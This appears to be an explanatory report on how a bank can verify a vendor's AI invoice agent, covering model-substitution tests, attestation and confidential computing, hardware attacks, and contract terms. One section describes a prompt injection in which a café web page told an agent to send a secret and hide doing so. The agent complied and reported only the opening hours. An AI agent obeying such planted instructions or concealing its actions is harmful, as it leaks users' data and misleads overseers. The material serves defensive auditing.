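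A substitute model is hardest to detect when it is closely related to the model the customer expects. In one setting, Mei and colleagues' test detected the previous release of the same model at most 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests.

### Why a closed model has no independent reference

If the bank uses an open-weight model, it can download the weights and produce reference answers on its own machines. It can't do this with Claude or GPT because their developers don't publish the weights, so every reference answer comes from the developer or a company the developer supplies. Fang and colleagues' test can show that a reseller's answers differ from OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI is running the model it advertises.

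Claude is also available through Amazon's and Google's clouds, so the bank could compare their answers with those from Anthropic's own service. A difference might expose a fault in one of the services, but the bank would have no independent check on the weights even if the answers matched, because Anthropic supplies the model to all three.

The bank can also compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues do this with "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. At the lowest temperature, a model usually begins its answer to a prompt with the same token every time, but on a border input the first token varies. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that the answer always begins with the same token.

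Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the redirect that Together AI had announced. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, though the models were inexpensive. The method doesn't work on every service, and it fails where the vendor hides the start of the model's output. It can alert the bank to a change, but it can't identify the change or show that the service was running the advertised model at the start.

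### How many runs a test needs

The bank might prefer to test whether the agent still gets invoices right. Suppose the expected model passes 80% of a test set and a cheaper one passes 70%. The bank runs the test on a trusted baseline and on the current service, and statisticians call each of these an arm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates, the number of runs per arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

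The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from 80% power. If the provider sends only some requests to the cheaper model, the overall pass rate lies between 70% and 80%.

| Requests sent to the cheaper model | Overall pass rate | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | About 290 |
| 30% | 77% | About 2,940 |
| 10% | 79% | About 25,600 |

With 30% substitution, the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to three. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so the bank needs about ten times as many runs. That is 2,940 runs in each of two arms, or nearly 6,000 in total, which is a lot for a routine check.

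Mei and colleagues could often detect a 10% substitution with only 200 requests because their test uses the probability of every token, while a pass-or-fail result gives one piece of information per task. But the test needs the model's weights, so the bank can't use it on a closed model.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A bank that runs a test with a 5% false positive rate every week should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so it should repeat a failed test before it complains to the vendor.

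### Replaying requests and proving the computation

A customer can also check individual answers by recording the inputs to a request and running the model on them again. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes this for agents, with a verifier that raises an alarm if the new output differs from the original by more than a declared tolerance. For the invoice agent, the verifier should rerun the model without carrying out the tool call, or it could draft the same payment twice.

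The tolerance is necessary because services rarely reproduce text exactly. Cai and colleagues ran their own copies of two models and compared the output with that of commercial services on 100 prompts. They never got an exact match, even though they always chose the most likely token. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that the consistency with which they reproduced their output varied 5.8-fold. A replay is therefore much better evidence for some models than for others.

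Passing many replays limits how much cheating could have gone undetected. If a share ε of answers would fail a replay, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If 100 randomly chosen answers all pass, the bank can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of answers would fail.

Replay works best with an open-weight model that the bank can run itself. With a closed model, the bank has to send the replay back to the vendor, so the vendor supplies both the original answer and the one used to check it. On a hosted agent service, the bank may also lack the full prompt, because the vendor's harness adds its own text.

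A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let the bank check an answer without rerunning the model. The vendor would publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It would then attach to each answer a proof that those weights had produced that output from a given input. If the bank had also received such proofs while testing the model, it would know that the weights had not changed since.

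The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. Zhou reports that verification takes 13.8 milliseconds in a design that uses zero-knowledge methods, but that figure doesn't cover proving a large model's entire computation. Cai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the overhead for large models was substantial, and current figures for a full response from a frontier model are hard to find. For now, the bank can't reasonably base its plans on such proofs. Hardware attestation can address the same question with less computation, if the vendor offers it.

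### When the model is the same but the agent changes

Even if the bank knew exactly which model was running, it wouldn't know what instructions the vendor had added. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on X with modified system prompts, because of rogue employees or faulty updates. Such changes can alter an agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights.

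Two tests of model identity respond differently to hidden instructions, and neither reveals what those instructions are. One endpoint was known to add its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. A flag can therefore mean that the instructions are new, not the model. Fang and colleagues designed their test to tolerate different system prompts, so a service can pass it after its instructions have changed.

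Changes to the harness can be even harder to notice. A vendor might change how much of a long invoice reaches the model, or how often the agent retries a failed search. Short questions sent directly to the model would not test either feature.

### Regression tests on the bank's own work

A regression test repeats tasks with known correct results to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. The bank could run several hundred old invoices through the whole agent, connected to test copies of the purchasing and payment systems. It would check the amount, account number and matching purchase order in each draft. The test should also include forged notices of new account numbers.

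The bank needs to run the test invoices before it starts using the agent, to set a baseline, and again after every announced change and at regular intervals in between. A different model, heavier compression, altered instructions or a new harness can show up in the results if they affect these tasks. The test invoices should look like ordinary ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise specially constructed queries and route them to the genuine model.

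The size of the test set determines what the bank can detect. About 290 runs per arm are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 70%, but not a rare failure. If the agent resists all of 100 forged notices, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, by the same arithmetic as for replays.

Brief faults are also easy to miss. Suppose a fault like Anthropic's routing error affects 16% of requests for an hour and lowers the pass rate on those requests from 80% to 70%. The overall pass rate falls only to 78.4%. To detect that drop reliably, the bank would need about 10,100 runs on the faulty service within that hour, and as many baseline runs for comparison. A fault that produces obvious nonsense would be much easier to catch.

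The clerks' corrections provide evidence from real work at no extra cost. If clerks normally correct 2% of the agent's drafts and the share rises to 6%, about 370 drafts from before the rise and 370 from after it would be enough to detect the change. A new supplier with an unusual invoice layout could also raise the share, so the bank should look at which drafts the clerks corrected.

When a regression test fails, the bank can try to narrow down the cause by sending the failed tasks directly to the same model with the bank's own prompt. If the model completes them correctly, the harness or the vendor's instructions are the more likely cause. If it fails tasks that it passed earlier in the same direct test, the model or the system serving it has probably changed.

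## What does confidential computing let a customer check?

Regression tests can alert the bank to a change, but they can't show what software the vendor's machines are running. Confidential computing, which can provide more direct evidence, means processing data inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from whoever operates the machine. Ordinary encryption protects an invoice on a disk or crossing a network, but a model usually has to work on readable text. Only the software inside the environment can read that text, so a vendor administrator can't simply copy it from memory.

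The bank can't directly see whether the vendor has turned this isolation on, so it needs an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the loaded software. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* uses an industry group's definition of confidential computing, which requires both isolation and attestation.

Researchers have also tried to use cryptography alone to hide data from the operator. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private AI services, the extra computation has so far made these methods impractical for large language models.

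### From a hash to a released key

Suppose the vendor runs the invoice agent's harness and model in a confidential virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs inside a trusted execution environment. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of the software it loads. It can combine several components into a single value, called a measurement, by repeating one step:

**New measurement** = hash of (old measurement, hash of the next component)

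If the machine loads its firmware, operating system and harness in that order, changing one line of the harness changes the final measurement. Nobody can practically construct different software that produces the same measurement.

The processor then uses a private key to sign a statement containing the measurement and a random number that the bank sent beforehand. The random number prevents the vendor from presenting an old statement as a new one. The manufacturer's certificates confirm that the private key belongs to a genuine processor. The statement should also identify the encryption key for the bank's connection. Otherwise the vendor could show the bank a genuine statement from one machine and receive the bank's invoices on another.

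The bank checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It should also reject machines with outdated firmware or with a debugging mode that lets the operator look inside. The bank should run the checking software itself or choose an independent party to run it, because if the vendor's own service does the checking, the bank is relying on the vendor's answer.

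The bank sends data only after attestation succeeds. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the same order, with the data or a proprietary model locked until then. The bank can automate this with a customer-managed key, an encryption key that it controls and can withdraw. It encrypts the night's invoices, and its key server releases the key only to a machine with an approved measurement. If the vendor has changed the harness since the bank approved it, the server withholds the key and the agent can't read the invoices.

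The measurement describes the software at the moment it loads. If an attacker exploits a bug in the harness an hour later, the measurement may stay the same. Withdrawing the key also doesn't erase invoices the machine has already decrypted.

### Where the expected hash comes from

The bank learns little from a matching hash unless it knows what the software behind it does. If the vendor publishes the source code and a way to rebuild the software exactly, the bank or an auditor can compile the code and check that the result has the same hash. They can then read the code to find out whether it stores invoices or sends them elsewhere.

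If the vendor publishes only the hash, the bank can tell whether the software has changed since the bank last checked it, but software that secretly copied every invoice from the start would pass the same test.

The bank could use a hash of the model's weights in the same way. With a closed model, the bank couldn't tell from the hash whether the file is the one the vendor advertises. But if it recorded the hash while testing the model in March, it could check in June that the service was still loading the same file. A compressed version would have a different hash. This check would take much less work than repeating the tests, provided that the measured software sends every request to those weights. The vendor also has to include the weights in what it attests, which the bank should confirm first.

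Software updates make these checks harder. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an abstract for a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, argues that attestation gives stronger guarantees than policies alone, but lists software updates among the open problems. Vendors may patch their services often, and each patch produces a new hash. If the bank reviews every build before accepting it, an urgent security fix could stop its agent for days. If it accepts anything the vendor has signed, the attestation shows only that the vendor approved the software, which the bank probably assumed already.

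A public log of builds is a reasonable compromise. The vendor adds each build to a log that it can't edit without being detected, and the bank accepts only builds in that log. The vendor could still publish bad software or give one bank a special version, but either would be recorded where outside researchers could find it.

### Adding the graphics processor

Large models usually run on graphics processors, which have their own memory. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary confidential virtual machines protect the main processor's memory but leave the graphics processor's memory exposed to the cloud operator. A vendor could therefore give the bank a valid attestation for the main processor while the invoices and the model's weights were unprotected on the graphics processor.

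Some newer graphics processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a confidential mode and produce their own signed evidence. The virtual machine checks this evidence and sets up an encrypted channel to the graphics processor before sending it any data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) noted that customers could rent such processors through Microsoft's Azure cloud by May 2025. The bank should ask for evidence from both the main processor and the graphics processor, and for evidence that they belong to the same protected system.

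Isolation from the operator also doesn't isolate customers from each other when their requests run in the same environment. Model servers often save time by reusing intermediate results when two requests begin with the same text, which can reveal to one customer what another has asked. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* by giving each user a separate cache. This is a setting in the model server, so a customer has to look for it in the software that the hash represents.

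### Attacks on the hardware

The bank still has to trust the processor makers, who design the isolation, write the firmware and issue the certificates used to verify every signature. It also has to trust whoever has physical possession of the machines.

In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical possession of a server can defeat confidential computing protections. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, did this on servers with an older type of memory. In October, the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which worked on newer servers that used Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines. They extracted keys that sign attestations and showed that an attacker could then make unprotected work on an Nvidia graphics processor appear protected.

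All three attacks required someone to attach equipment to the server. The equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, so the main obstacle was getting physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. Nvidia said that physical security at data centres reduces the risk.

This is a serious problem for remote customers, because a forged attestation passes every check described above, and the bank can't tell from the signature that an attacker has copied the key. But an attacker would need access to the right hardware, which most of the vendor's staff don't have, so confidential computing can still protect the bank against a curious administrator or a thief with a stolen password.

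In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security published StackWarp, an attack that doesn't need physical access. They showed that someone who controlled a host machine's software could interfere with confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. AMD released a fix, but a machine without it could still produce an attestation with a valid signature, so the bank should also check the firmware version in the attestation.

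The physical attacks matter more when the bank doesn't know who has the machines. A large cloud company can restrict and record access to its data centres, though the bank must rely on the company or its auditors for evidence of this. A marketplace that rents computing power from many small operators can't control access as easily, since an operator may have unlimited access to its own server. The bank should ask where the machines are and who can open them, even when a seller advertises that customers don't need to trust anyone.

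### Attesting everything that shapes an agent

An agent's behaviour depends on much more than its own program. Bodea and colleagues give the example of a financial-compliance agent that uses another company's model, a small set of extra weights that adapt it, several outside tools and a second agent that finds documents. A hash of the compliance agent's program would cover few of these components.

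Omega combines measurements of the components into one attested identity. The bank could use this identity to check the invoice agent's code and prompts, the model and its extra weights, and any helper agent. Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and separates them using privilege levels that the processor enforces. The agents and the model run at the lowest level, so a compromised agent can't change the software that supervises it.

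That supervising software also enforces a policy for each agent, such as one that limits the invoice agent to a list of permitted actions. Omega checks each request outside the agent, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't rewrite the policy. It then records the action in a tamper-evident log, along with the agent's identity, its input and the policy that applied. Bodea and colleagues tested these policies with MCP-SecBench, a collection of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. They report that the policies stopped a range of attacks while the agents kept working.

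Running each agent in its own confidential virtual machine would be slow. Bodea and colleagues found that one takes about 18 seconds to start. They also simulated 10,000 agents handling a million prompts over 12 hours. When each agent had its own machine, the median wait before an agent could run was about 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers, a lighter way to separate programs. The slowest 1% of waits were at least 38 seconds, over 22 times as long as with containers. Storage was also slower, with 28% fewer random reads per second than on an ordinary virtual machine.

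Omega avoids much of this by sharing one machine and reusing the measurements of parts that don't change. Its designers report that it matches the performance of deployments without confidential computing. An 18-second start would hardly matter to a bank that runs one agent each night, but it would matter to a vendor that starts thousands on demand.

Omega doesn't defend against physical attacks, or against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. Its protection also depends on a component continuing to behave as its measurement implies after it passes the checks. When an agent uses an outside tool on an ordinary server, Omega can confirm which service it has reached and limit what the agent sends, but it can't control what the service does with the data.

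### A protected agent can still leak

Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany demonstrated a leak that attestation alone wouldn't prevent. They ran an agent inside a confidential virtual machine, gave it a made-up secret and told it not to share the secret outside. Later they asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address for "verification" and not to mention doing so. The agent sent the secret, and its final answer gave only the opening hours.

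The hardware had worked as designed, because the agent itself sent the secret out. A confidential virtual machine doesn't restrict its own software's network connections, so the software has to set any limits. If a forged notice leads the invoice agent to draft a payment to the wrong account, an attestation would show only that the approved software drafted it.

Shiina and colleagues propose that data should stay inside the protected environment unless the software first records what it is about to send, to whom and why. They call this "confine or declare". Their system, CORDE, sends each record to a log in a separate trusted execution environment and releases the data only after receiving confirmation. In the café case, the user could find the secret in the log. The researchers then had a second agent investigate inside the protected environment. It traced the leak to the café's page and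 reported this to the provider without revealing the secret.

Attesting the agent and the log separately would let a vendor run two genuine logs, write the embarrassing records to one and show the customer the other. CORDE therefore gives each log a public key, and the customer checks which log the agent is tied to before sending any data. When the customer later asks for its records, the log signs the number of the latest one. If that number is 41, the customer should have records 1 to 41, and a gap would reveal a missing record.

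CORDE added little delay. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without the declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Both versions ran in confidential virtual machines, so the increase measures the delay from the declarations, not from confidential computing as a whole. Agents made about 19 tool calls per task, and each declaration took about 43 milliseconds. The researchers also recorded requests independently on the tools' side, and all 13,402 matched a declaration.

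One log could handle 877 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once. A vendor that already runs agents in confidential machines therefore has little reason to refuse this kind of record because of cost. Building the system is harder, because someone has to check every route by which data might leave. CORDE's automatic checker covers much of the agent's code, including its libraries, but it doesn't cover the model server, so the customer has to trust that server.

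The log also has limits as evidence. It lets the bank discover a leak only after the secret has gone. A dishonest vendor could also hide data in a harmless-looking message, which the log would record but the bank couldn't interpret. Shiina and colleagues assume that vendors avoid tricks that leave evidence. The log can also become unavailable if too many of its machines fail, though the customer would then see an error rather than a record that looks complete.

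### What customers can check in current services

The bank can check the most when it rents a confidential machine and loads its own software. It chooses the harness, calculates the expected measurement itself and can load an open-weight model whose files it has already hashed. Shiina and colleagues did this on Azure with a single H100 and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Their agent completed 13% of the AppWorld tasks, with or without declarations. They attribute the low completion rate to the model and their agent setup. A bank would probably want a stronger model and more hardware.

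Several companies host open-weight models in trusted execution environments and sell access to them. *Private AI inference*, a post by Agar for one such company, Chutes, warns that sellers use "private AI inference" for very different arrangements. Sometimes the term means only an endpoint reserved for one customer, or a model inside the customer's own cloud account. Chutes offers end-to-end encryption as an option for eligible work, so customers have to check that their requests use it.

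Phala, another seller, runs a gateway that passes requests to other companies' protected machines. Phala's *Private Inference* explains that every response comes with a receipt number. The customer can fetch the signed receipt, confirm that it matches the response and check the signature against a fresh attestation of the gateway. The receipt also points to separate evidence for the host that ran the model. The bank could keep the receipt and the host evidence with the record of each draft payment, and its auditor could check the receipt without asking Phala.

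Phala's *Inférence privée* lists seven hosts, which serve models from the DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen families, among others. It also reports 41.6 billion tokens a day through the marketplace OpenRouter in late October 2026, so customers use such services at scale. But Phala presents the host's evidence as material for a deeper audit. A customer that checks only the receipt has verified the gateway but not the machine that processed its prompt.

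### An attestation label on Claude

The distinction between gateway and host matters most when a reseller offers a closed model. Suppose a reseller sells access to Claude with the badge "runs in a trusted execution environment". The reseller can attest its own gateway, but it doesn't have Claude's weights, so the gateway has to send each prompt to machines run by Anthropic or by a cloud company that serves Claude, where other software decrypts and processes it. Unless the reseller also supplies evidence from those machines, the badge covers only the gateway.

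If the bank can inspect an attested gateway's code and match it to the hash, it can still check that the gateway keeps no copies and sends requests for Claude only to Anthropic's official address. The second check would guard against the kind of substitution that Zhang and colleagues found among unofficial resellers. The bank still couldn't check which model Anthropic ran or how long Anthropic kept the prompt.

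The bank can settle the question by asking the reseller for the measurement of the software that loads the model's weights. A reseller that can provide only the gateway's measurement should describe its product as a private route to Claude, not as private inference.

### The private clouds of the large developers

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta run private AI clouds in production. It says these offer weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption because users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse, among others.

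Apple's Private Cloud Compute gives outsiders the most to inspect. Apple publishes its software builds in a public log, and a user's device automatically checks that a server attests to one of those builds before sending it a request. *OpenPcc* contrasts Apple's attestable cloud with Google's, whose software is closed source, so outsiders have less to compare an attestation with. Both companies built these clouds mainly for features on people's own devices, so the bank can't move its invoice agent to either one.

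OpenAI's Private Inference is closer to what the bank needs. OpenAI introduced it on 29 September 2026 and began testing it with a small group of customers in November (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Prompts and responses stay encrypted outside attested environments, and OpenAI's engineers are not supposed to be able to read them during processing. A separate system, Private Safety Processing, screens for misuse. Private Inference is in alpha, with a developer preview and no date for general release. OpenAI hasn't published a price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026). Ansari's September statement that OpenAI documented no confidential inference is therefore out of date.

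OpenAI has made its aim clear. A job advertisement, OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, describes using trusted execution environments to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI". Neither news report explains how much of this a customer can verify for itself. A bank that joins the pilot should find out whether it can:

- obtain the raw signed evidence, and not just a message that verification succeeded
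- inspect the software behind each measurement, or read an independent review of it
- get evidence for the graphics processors and the model's weights
- refuse an update, or at least learn of it before sending more data

The bank should also ask whether the protected environment includes the harness. If OpenAI's agent software runs outside that environment, it reads the invoices before they reach the protected model. The bank could avoid this by running the harness itself and using Private Inference only for the model.

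Anthropic's paper presents a "sketch, or reference design" for a confidential inference system and says that its discussion of threats isn't a comprehensive security review. The design aims to protect customers' data, which benefits customers, and the model's weights, which benefits the vendor. A vendor could use trusted execution environments to prevent theft of its weights without giving customers any evidence about how their prompts are handled. The bank would therefore need more than a statement that Claude or another model runs on confidential hardware. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* described Anthropic's work as a white paper without an implementation that others could deploy.

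The table compares what a customer could check in late 2026.

| Service | Stage | What a customer can check | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented confidential machine with the customer's software | Available | Hash of its own software and open-weight model, with evidence from both processors | Processor makers and physical security |
| Protected hosting of open-weight models, such as Phala's | Available | Gateway's attestation, signed receipts and the host's evidence | Code it hasn't reviewed and the host's physical security |
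| Attested gateway to a closed model | Depends on the reseller | Gateway's software and where it sends requests | Everything the model's vendor does |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In production for Apple's features | Device checks each server against published builds | Apple's hardware and physical security |
| Google's private AI cloud | In production for Google's features | Less than with Apple, because the software is closed source | Google's account of its software |
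| OpenAI's Private Inference | Alpha, small pilot | Attested environments; the reports don't describe the evidence customers receive | OpenAI's account of anything the evidence leaves out |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | Reference design | Only the published design | Anthropic's ordinary commitments |

If the bank wants strong evidence now and can accept an open-weight model, it could run the invoice agent on a rented confidential machine and use its own key server to control when the agent can read the mail. It would still need to limit drafts in the payment system, which must check an attested agent's requests as strictly as any others. If the bank needs a closed model, it could send that model only the fields needed to match invoices with purchase orders and keep the account numbers on its own machines.

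## What can contracts, certificates and audits secure?

When the bank can't check something itself, it can ask the vendor to promise it, and to pay if the promise is broken. Standard contracts offer customers little of either. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that many of them leave the customer with the compliance consequences if an agent breaks the law, even though the supplier largely controls whether the agent keeps to the permissions the customer has set.

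Clifford Chance earns fees from negotiating such contracts, so it has an interest in finding fault with them. But the largest vendors' published terms mostly support its criticisms.

### Who answers for what the agent does

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions that dots and "related agentic features" take on their behalf. Customers must also set suitable limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts for incorrect payments. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no clause specific to agents, but they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the output.

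The bank should bear the loss when it made the mistake, such as connecting its agent to the wrong mailbox. But OpenAI's clause makes no exception for cases where the bank disabled an action and OpenAI's software performed it anyway.

A warranty that the service will match its documentation would help in that case. The May 2025 text of OpenAI's Services Agreement warrants that it will do so in "all material respects". OpenAI's documentation describes what happens when an administrator disables an action, so the bank could argue that the failure breached the warranty. The bank would have a much weaker argument if the agent drafted a payment to a forged account number, because OpenAI doesn't promise accurate output. OpenAI replaced this agreement in January 2026, so the bank should check that its own agreement still has the warranty.

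Anthropic gives no such warranty. It provides its services "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate or free of errors.

Both companies also cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the bank pays €40,000 a year for its agent and loses €300,000 because the platform failed to apply a setting, it could recover at most €40,000 under the cap. OpenAI lifts the cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which are hard to prove. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a third-party record of the version in force since January, shows that OpenAI kept the 12-month cap.

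Both vendors also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits. In the May 2025 text, OpenAI made exceptions to that exclusion, but not to the cap, for breaches of confidentiality and of its security measures. A customer whose data leaked could therefore claim for lost business but couldn't recover more than a year's fees.

Customers have even less protection for features in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for beta services to $1,000 or 12 months of fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepted no liability for features it labelled alpha, beta or preview. A bank that joins the Private Inference pilot should check whether the same exclusion applies.

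Vendors offer one protection without a cap, an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it for claims that their services or output infringe somebody's intellectual property. It doesn't cover a claim by a supplier whose payment the agent sent elsewhere. Both vendors also exclude some intellectual property claims that arise from combining their output with other companies' products, which an agent does whenever it uses a connector.

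The customer also indemnifies the vendor. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer covers OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to "Customer Content", which includes the model's output. If the unpaid supplier sued OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover the cost from the bank. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the data customers put in and about uses that break its rules, but not about output in general.

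### Four sets of standard terms

The table compares the main business terms of four vendors. The Microsoft and Salesforce columns outline the companies' long-standing standard agreements, which large customers often amend, so a buyer should check each entry against its own contract.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions | Customer is responsible | Customer is responsible for all activity under its account | Customer is responsible for its users' breaches of the agreement | Customer is responsible for its users' compliance |
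| Warranty | Service matches documentation (May 2025 text) | None for the service or its output | Service meets its service-level agreement | Service matches documentation |
| Usual liability cap | 12 months of payments | 12 months of fees | 12 months of payments for the product | 12 months of fees |
| Customer's audit | Once a year at customer's expense; a summary of audit reports may replace it | Usually once a year at customer's expense | Audit reports first, further audit if they don't suffice | Audit reports first, further audit on request |
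| Notice of a personal data breach | Without undue delay | Within 48 hours | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |
| New subcontractors | 30 days to object | 15 days to object | Advance notice and a right to cancel | 30 days to object |
| Changes to terms | 30 days' notice if OpenAI considers them material | 30 days after posting | Mostly at renewal | Usually by written agreement |

Microsoft's warranty covers less than it may appear to, because service-level agreements mainly cover uptime. An agent that stayed online all night while drafting payments to the wrong account would still meet the warranty.

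Vendors' promises to report breaches cover only part of what the bank needs to know. OpenAI (2025) commits in its data processing addendum to telling customers about breaches that affect personal data. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* is better because it sets a deadline of 48 hours after the company becomes aware of a breach, but it also applies only to personal data. Neither addendum requires the vendor to tell customers when a fault has left gaps in an audit log, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot, or when an agent has ignored its settings.

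The right to object to subcontractors also differs in strength. If OpenAI and a customer can't resolve an objection within 30 days, either can end the affected services, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the remaining period. Anthropic promises only to look for a solution in good faith, though its customers can leave at any time.

### Terms that change after the bank signs

A customer that doesn't negotiate accepts terms the vendor can change. Anthropic's changes take effect 30 days after it posts them, and it has used its terms to override zero data retention for some models. OpenAI decides whether a change is material enough to require 30 days' notice. If OpenAI materially reduces what a service can do, the customer has five business days from receiving the notice to decide whether to leave, which is little time for a bank to test an alternative.

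Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the company's log of edits to its licensing terms, lists four edits to its rules on responsible use of AI between May and November. Microsoft describes two of them as minor updates for clarity. Such a log is useful but may be incomplete. It has no entry for a June change reported by SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, which says Microsoft also removed a label showing that its copyright commitment covered Copilot Studio.

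A signed order form gives some protection. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's later changes didn't apply to order forms both sides had already signed, except for features launched afterwards. The order form also took priority if it conflicted with the other documents. But OpenAI's current *Service terms*, which include the clause on agents, state that they prevail over the customer's agreement. The bank should put anything it negotiates in the signed order form, with a sentence stating that the order form prevails.

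Some government buyers have better terms. A version of OpenAI's agreement for US federal agencies refers to OpenAI's policies as they stood on the agreement's effective date, not to later versions.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

A warranty that the product will match its documentation appears in 17% of AI contracts and 42% of contracts for ordinary online software, according to Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology. Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies contracts. People who argue that AI contracts are unusually weak often cite this comparison.

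The comparison is weaker evidence than its precision suggests. Mack describes the AI contracts as "a sampling" from various vendors, but doesn't say how many there were, how TermScout chose them or when they were in force. If there were only 30, for example, 17% would be five contracts. TermScout had data on thousands of technology agreements, but that doesn't show how many were for AI. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* also explains that benchmarks for AI clauses are still developing.

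The article also reports that only 17% of the AI contracts committed the vendor to complying with all applicable laws, compared with 36% of ordinary software contracts.

Averages are also a poor guide to a particular vendor's terms, and the bank would learn more from an hour with the vendor's contract than from any of these percentages. Mack found that 92% of the AI contracts gave vendors broader rights to use customer data than they needed to provide the service, but OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers that, by default, they won't train models on their data. The two companies differ on the documentation warranty.

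### What the certificates cover

Vendors usually answer questions about their internal controls with an auditor's report or a certificate. Anthropic provides these on written request, and OpenAI's customers can ask for the latest reports once a year. Three such documents are common, and each involves an outside examiner.

In a SOC 2 Type II examination, an independent accounting firm tests whether the vendor's controls worked over a period, usually three to 12 months. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. If the vendor's rule is to remove a departing employee's access within a day, the auditor might check whether it did so for 25 departures. A Type I report examines only whether the controls were suitably designed on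 one date, so the bank should ask for Type II.

An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a vendor manages information security. A certification body checks that the vendor identifies its security risks, chooses controls to address them and reviews whether those controls work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The vendor keeps a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and explains any it has left out.

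ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to the management of AI. The certification body examines, among other things, who is responsible for an AI system, how the vendor assesses its effects on people, how the vendor handles data, and how it monitors the system in use. This certificate also usually runs for three years with yearly checks. The standard sets no minimum for accuracy or resistance to prompt injection. A vendor whose agent often misreads invoices could still hold a valid certificate if it had a proper process for assessing and handling that risk.

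None of the three involves testing the bank's agent. The examiners study the vendor's organisation, usually by taking samples, and have never seen the bank's instructions, its connectors or its suppliers' invoices. The vendor may also have replaced the model since their visit. The examiners can show, for example, that the vendor reviews changes to the software that enforces permissions, which makes a faulty update less likely, but not that the setting the bank relies on will work at any given time.

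A SOC 2 report is usually the most useful to a customer because it describes individual tests and any failures the auditor found. The bank should check four things in it:

- whether the system under examination includes the agent service, and not just the vendor's older products
- whether the vendor chose processing integrity, which covers complete, accurate and authorised processing
- which suppliers the auditor left out, such as the cloud company that runs the machines
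- which controls the auditor assumed the customer would operate itself

Anthropic also gives customers a summary of its latest penetration test, in which outside specialists attack its systems to find weaknesses. This is closer to a technical test, but a system that keeps intruders out can still run an agent that treats a forged notice as genuine.

The Cloud Security Alliance, whose customer guidelines recommend checking such reports for gaps, provides a more specific list of questions. The first version of its AI Controls Matrix, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives in 18 areas, including identity, logging and model security. The matrix assigns responsibilities to the companies involved, including the model provider, the application provider and the customer. A vendor can answer a matching questionnaire and publish its answers. Unless an outsider has checked them, these are the vendor's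 own statements, so the bank would do better to pick the dozen answers that matter to its agent and request evidence for each. For logging, the evidence could be an exported record of a test run.

### Where the law helps the buyer

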